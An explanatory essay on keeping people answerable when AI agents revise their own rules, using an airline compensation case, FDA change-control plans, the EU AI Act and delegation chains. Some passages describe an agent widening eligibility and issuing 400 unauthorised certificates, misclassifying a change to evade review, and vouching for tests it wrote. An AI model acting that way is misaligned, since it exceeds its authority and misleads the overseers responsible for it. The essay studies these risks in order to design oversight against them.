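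The airline's case supports some of each view. Large companies have long had a rule that only certain managers may change who gets paid, and that rule would have prevented the loss. The airline failed to apply it because nobody thought of an agent's notes as part of the compensation policy. A monthly audit would also have been too slow, since the agent issued 400 certificates in two weeks. The airline can therefore keep the existing idea of who should answer, but it needs new ways to alert the right person to a change in time.

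The legal debate is similar. In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, the lawyer Matthias Artzt and the AI researcher John deVadoss argue that legal rules presuppose human conduct, whereas harm from agents often comes from a combination of factors, such as poor data, ambiguous instructions and too much authority. They want legal duties to follow from the decision to let an agent act without prior review, and companies to agree in advance how to divide responsibility. Moffatt suggests that ordinary negligence law can handle a claim from a customer misled by one company, but the case offers much less guidance when an airline, a developer and the supplier of the underlying model blame one another.

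Contracts can settle some of that in advance, and within the airline a named owner can settle more. But naming an owner isn't enough if that person can't stop the agent, because they would take the blame for harm they couldn't prevent. According to ITPro's article, the owner of an AI workflow needs the authority to change or suspend it. For the compensation rule, that owner should be the manager who decides which passengers qualify, and the agent shouldn't be able to widen the rule until she has seen the new wording.

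## What records and change procedures keep people answerable?

The manager responsible for the airline's compensation rule can't answer for a change she never saw, and she can't explain a change afterwards if nobody kept the old wording. So the airline needs a record of every change to what its agent does, including changes to the agent's notes and to the model behind it. The airline also has to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without her.

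### What to write down

To reconstruct a change, an outsider needs a record of the evidence that prompted it, the old and new text, who or what proposed it, the tests, who approved it and under what authority, when it took effect, and how to undo it. The table shows a hypothetical record for the $50 certificate, as if the airline had sent the agent's proposal to the rule owner.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
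| Evidence | A tester at the developer marked one refusal as a mistake. The passenger was a gold member with a confirmed delay who kept her booking. The tester has no authority over the rule. |
| Old text | "Offer $50 per passenger after a confirmed delay if the customer changes or cancels the booking and is a silver or gold member, has travel insurance or flies business." |
| Agent's proposal | "Offer $50 per passenger after any confirmed delay." |
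| Approved text | "Offer $50 per passenger after a confirmed delay if the customer is a silver or gold member, has travel insurance or flies business. She doesn't have to change the booking." |
| Proposed by | The customer-service agent (with the versions of its model and instructions). The rule owner reworded the proposal. |
| Tests | 60 past complaints, 20 of which the airline should refuse. The agent's proposal paid 15 of those 20, and the approved text paid none. |
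| Approved by | The compensation manager, whose job includes deciding who qualifies. She read all three texts. |
| In force | From 9 a.m. on 12 October 2026, for complaints that arrive after that time |
| How to undo it | Restore the previous version everywhere the agent keeps a copy, and list the certificates issued in the meantime |

The manager can compare the texts side by side and see the eligibility conditions that the agent's one-line summary left out. The record should also link to individual payments. If each certificate carries the version number of the rule it was issued under, the airline can list everyone a faulty version affected without searching through two weeks of conversations.

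In *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, Haryanto proposes linking each action to the mandate that authorises it and to the evidence behind it. When a piece of evidence changes, software marks every conclusion that depended on it as stale, and the agent can't act on those conclusions until it has worked them out again. When the maintainers of the airline benchmark reversed their answer key on delay compensation, such links would have identified every note that an agent had revised to fit the old key. In Haryanto's design, a responsible person or institution writes each mandate, which has an expiry date and names someone to take over cases outside it. The agent can't create, change or revoke a mandate. Haryanto presents the design as a concept and leaves building and testing it to future work.

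The agent also shouldn't control the record. Dykstra warns that when an agent writes a change, the tests for it and the summary of the results, it is vouching for its own work. The airline should therefore use tests the agent didn't write, and prevent it from editing the tests, the log or the approval rules.

### What an agent may do, propose or never do

*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) proposes an Agentic Delegation Policy, a document that sets out an agent's authority before deployment and sorts its actions into three tiers. The paper's main example is an agent that prepares hospital patients for discharge. The last column of the table applies the same tiers to changes the airline's agent might make to its own rules.

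| Tier | Hospital agent | Airline agent's own rules |
|---|---|---|
| May do alone | Read the patient's chart and compare medication lists | Correct a date calculation in its notes |
| May only propose | Draft discharge instructions for a clinician | Draft new wording on who qualifies for a certificate |
| May never do | Sign discharge orders or change standing medication orders | Edit the log or the list of changes that need approval |

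The policy also specifies when the agent must stop. For example, the hospital agent gives up control if data are still missing from a chart after two hours. Arora and colleagues point out that letting an agent keep trying is a decision, and that leaving this decision out of the specification often causes runaway behaviour.

For later changes, the policy specifies how to number versions, what results a new version must achieve, which old tests to repeat, how to go back to an earlier version and how to respond to incidents. Replacing the model counts as a change even if nobody edits a rule. The hospital then has to repeat every test of the boundaries between tiers and of when the agent hands a case to a person, and get clinical approval after that. Testing accuracy alone wouldn't be enough, because a new model could make fewer mistakes on medication lists and still be more likely to sign an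 order that it should leave to a doctor.

Arora and colleagues developed the policy with advice from two experienced practitioners and illustrated it with two examples. They describe testing it on real systems as the next step, so there is no evidence yet that it prevents harm. They also ask whether staff would update such a policy after an incident. If staff didn't, an investigator might rely on limits that the agent no longer had.

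The three tiers don't distinguish between loosening a limit and tightening it. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes software for agents that spend money, in which the owner must biometrically confirm critical changes, such as raising a spending limit or widening an agent's powers. The agent can request these changes but can't make them. This protects the owner's money, but an airline can also harm people by tightening a rule. If its agent decided that insurance no longer qualified anyone for a certificate, the airline would save money and insured passengers would lose out. The rule owner should therefore approve changes to eligibility whether they loosen or tighten it.

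### When agents delegate to other agents

Suppose the airline's agent asks a claims agent to assess a complaint, and the claims agent asks a third agent to look up the flight. The rule owner may not know that the third agent exists. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) sets out what each party in such a chain should do.

The claims agent has to check the third agent's work. It then sends the airline's agent its own result and signed statements about the work it passed on. The airline's agent checks the result and verifies that the claims agent checked the third agent's work properly. Each agent answers to the one that gave it the work, so the claims agent can't excuse a wrong answer by blaming the third agent.

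Permissions should shrink at each step of delegation. The third agent needs to read one flight's records, so it gets read-only access to those and no power to issue certificates. If an agent starts behaving suspiciously, the system should cancel its permissions along the whole chain. The parties also keep a record that nobody can alter of who delegated what to whom.

For long chains of agents, Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. One reason is that small misunderstandings can spread when each agent carries out any request that looks acceptable. If each handover has a 95% chance of preserving a condition such as "members only", and errors are independent, the condition has about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of surviving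 five handovers.

A digital signature proves who made a statement and that nobody has changed it, but the statement may still be false. If the claims agent misreads a flight record and signs its report, the airline gets an authentic report with a mistake in it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest having a trusted third party certify each agent's checking process. An AI agent can't pay damages unless somebody gives it money, so a firebreak works only if a company accepts liability for the agent or has put up a deposit. The paper proposes this framework but doesn't measure whether it reduces errors or losses.

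### Approving changes in advance

If the rule owner has to approve every change separately, she becomes a bottleneck. American medical-device law offers an alternative. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews a significant change to a device before the maker can introduce it, but a maker can ask the FDA, in a predetermined change control plan, to authorise a set of future changes along with the device.

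The current guidance on such plans for AI devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the National Law Review dates to 18 August 2025. It recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. Suppose a company sells software that measures how well the heart pumps from ultrasound images, and it wants to retrain the software for a new type of scanner:

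| Part of the plan | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the software on images from the new scanner |
| Modification protocol | Test it on images from several hospitals that played no part in training, and release it only if the error stays below a stated limit on both old and new scanners |
| Impact assessment | More patients can use the software, but accuracy could fall on older scanners, so the company will test those separately |

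For example, in February 2020 the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that guides medical staff as they take ultrasound images of the heart, with a change control plan. This was almost three years before Congress wrote such plans into law. According to Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of the previous version of the guidance, the law also lets the FDA require a plan to include performance requirements and a duty to notify if the changed device doesn't work as intended.

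The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar about that previous version, explains how a maker uses an authorised plan. The maker first checks whether the plan lists the particular change, then whether it has followed the plan's methods and met its performance criteria. If both are true, the maker can introduce the change without another FDA review but must document the change and its analysis. Otherwise, the maker has to work out whether it needs a new submission. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) says flatly that it will, although the FDA presenters allowed for exceptions.

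The guidance isn't binding and makers don't have to use plans, but a plan doesn't permit unlimited changes. The FDA Law Blog (2025) notes that the FDA recommends a "limited number" of modifications. King & Spalding, summarizing a 2024 draft that covers all types of device, explains that a plan should contain only a few specific changes that the maker can verify. Healthcare Dive reports that the changes must also stay within the device's intended use. A plan can cover automatic changes, including those in a device that keeps learning after release. But a maker generally can't use a plan to change the plan itself, because the FDA has to review that change too.

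The FDA addresses the accumulation of changes in two ways. The impact assessment must cover the planned changes both individually and in combination. And when a company seeks clearance for a new device on the grounds that it resembles an existing one, it must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes were made under the existing device's plan. Otherwise, small changes could add up over a series of comparisons until a new device differed greatly from anything the FDA had reviewed.

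The guidance describes what makers should submit, so it isn't evidence that the plans make devices safer. Researchers could test that by comparing recalls and injuries for devices with and without plans. But makers choose whether to have a plan, and those that do may already be more careful.

### Changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains a similar idea. The provider of a high-risk system must put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented don't count as substantial.

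| | FDA plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the planned changes | The FDA | The provider itself for most of the listed high-risk uses, an outside body for some systems |
| What happens to an unplanned change | It usually needs a new submission if it is significant | It needs a new assessment if it is substantial |
| Can companies rely on it in October 2026? | Yes | Not yet |

A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. An airline that bought such an agent and let it rewrite its own rules could therefore become responsible for the agent's compliance.

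High-risk systems must also log events automatically, including those that could help identify a risk or a substantial modification. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. This may be too short for a dispute, since the tribunal in the Air Canada case ruled more than a year after the booking, and a company that deleted its logs after six months could have lost the conversation by then. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must also assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it, and the system's design must let them understand its limits, override it and stop it.

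These duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, because the Omnibus postponed them until December 2027 or later. The Act's original bans, such as those on some forms of social scoring, have applied since February 2025. An agent that issues $50 certificates probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway, so the airline would have to adopt such procedures voluntarily.

### An agent that changes its rules every day

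A device maker can list a few changes and test each one thoroughly, but an agent that revises its notes every day makes hundreds of changes a year, many in response to gaps that nobody foresaw. The airline could instead approve types of change, such as "clarifications", but then someone has to decide which type a change belongs to. If the agent decides, it may classify "any confirmed delay" as a clarification.

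The airline could classify changes by their effects instead. Before a revision takes effect, software would run the old and new versions on the same test cases. If the agent makes the same decision in every case, the revision can go ahead. If anybody gains or loses a certificate, the rule owner has to review it. The agent could then correct wording freely but couldn't change who gets a certificate without that review. This works only as well as the test cases, so a revision that affected only unaccompanied children would pass if no test case included one.

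For less important decisions, the airline might let the agent change a few outcomes without asking. Small approved changes can then add up. Let D(A, B) be the share of test cases on which versions A and B give different decisions, W₀ the last version that the rule owner reviewed in full, and Wₜ the version after t revisions. Then

D(W₀, Wₜ) ≤ D(W₀, W₁) + D(W₁, W₂) + … + D(Wₜ₋₁, Wₜ)

If each revision may change 1% of decisions, 30 revisions could change as many as 30%. A cumulative limit prevents this. Suppose the airline also requires D(W₀, Wₜ) to stay at or below 5%. If each revision changes a different 1% of decisions, the agent can make five revisions, but the sixth must wait for the rule owner. The airline should compare each version directly with W₀ instead of adding up the changes, because later revisions may reverse earlier ones.

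A limit on the number of decisions counts a $50 certificate the same as a $5,000 refund, so the airline also needs a limit on money. If certificates that the last fully reviewed version of the rule would not have allowed could cost no more than $1,000 in total without the owner's approval, the airline would have issued 20 of them under the faulty rule before stopping, instead of 400. This spending limit is easy to enforce when software can check eligibility under the old version.

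Cumulative limits don't show whether the whole rulebook makes sense, so every month or quarter the rule owner should read the complete current version as if it were new, together with a sample of real decisions. The current version should become the new W₀ only after this review, because the cumulative limit would never take effect if W₀ moved after every routine approval. Expiry dates like those in Haryanto's mandates would prompt such a review, although a busy manager could renew a mandate without reading it.

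### A log doesn't show that anyone understood

The supervisor's approval of the faulty certificate rule would appear in a perfect log with her name and the exact time, but she didn't know what she had approved. Dykstra's proposal, accountable partial understanding, starts from the fact that nobody fully understands a complicated system. People can still specify which part they understand, on what evidence, and who is responsible for it. Dykstra sets six conditions, which the table applies to the certificate rule:

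| Condition | What it could mean for the airline |
|---|---|
| Clear scope and assumptions | The rule covers the airline's own flights and assumes that the flight data are correct |
| Evidence that others can inspect | The manager can open the test cases as well as the agent's summary |
| Assigned responsibility | A named manager accepts the evidence and the remaining uncertainty |
| Visible unknowns | The record lists what nobody has tested, such as flights with a partner airline |
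| Ability to act | The manager can suspend the rule, and a passenger can challenge a refusal |
| Maintenance over time | A new model or type of ticket triggers another check |

The list of unknowns should affect what the agent does. If nobody has tested it on complaints about partner flights, it could send those complaints to a person until somebody does. Dykstra also thinks different people need different information. An auditor may need every test result, while a passenger needs to know which decision affected her and how to challenge it.

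The airline can use Dykstra's two tests to check whether this works in practice. Evidence linkage tests whether someone can trace an action back to its evidence, its assumptions and a responsible person. The airline could try this with certificates picked at random. Invalidation latency measures how long the system takes to detect that earlier evidence no longer applies. The airline could withdraw a tester's label as an exercise and time how long the notes based on it take to lose their effect. The faulty rule led to about 29 certificates a day, so catching it after three days would have limited the airline's loss to about $4,300 instead of $20,000.

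Neither test shows what an approver understood. Tomašev and colleagues suggest making human experts explain their judgements in detail. Before showing the manager the results, the airline could also ask her to predict how the new wording would apply to five cases, including some the agent should refuse. A supervisor who had read only "Certificates no longer depend on changing the booking" would probably predict that the agent would refuse a passenger with no membership, no insurance and an economy seat, and then discover that it would pay.

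Dykstra calls the proposal a framework, not a finished method, and how to measure such accountability is still an open question. The framework can't reveal risks that nobody has thought of. Companies may also have reason to keep the list of unknowns short, because a plaintiff could cite a written admission that nobody had tested partner flights. An empty list is therefore weak evidence that a company has tested everything.

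### Seeing and correcting what an agent has inferred

Detailed records make changes easier to explain, but they can also suggest things about people that they have never told anyone. A travel agent's notes on a customer might include her meal choices, which can suggest her religion, and her regular trips to a city with a cancer hospital, which can suggest that she is ill.

An Agentic Delegation Policy has to specify what the agent may remember, about whom and for how long. The hospital agent deletes a patient's details when the case closes and may keep only anonymised patterns. This conflicts with the unalterable records that both Haryanto and Tomašev and colleagues want. One compromise is to keep personal evidence separate from the permanent change record. The airline could then delete the gold member's conversation on schedule and keep a short note that a tester had objected to a refusal,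 but nobody could later check whether the tester was right. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest cryptographic proofs, which let an agent show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. However, these proofs can't show that the agent drew a fair conclusion about someone's tastes.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to get a copy of their personal data and to have a company correct inaccurate data. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about exam scripts, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments can be personal data about the candidate. An agent's written opinion of a traveller is probably personal data about her too. She can exercise these rights more easily if the agent keeps its inferences in plain language, as CLIPR does, than if they exist only as numbers inside a model.

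Suppose an agent's notes contain "prefers cheap flights with layovers", but the traveller booked those flights because her former employer insisted on them. She should be able to delete the inference, even though the booking records are accurate. The agent also has to remember her correction and give it more weight than the old bookings, or it will draw the same conclusion again. If it has shared the inference with other agents, the correction has to reach them too.

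She shouldn't be able to change everything in the notes, though. If they also contain "doesn't qualify for delay certificates", she should be able to correct a wrong membership level but not rewrite the airline's rule. To get the rule changed, she needs a way to challenge the decision with the manager responsible for it.
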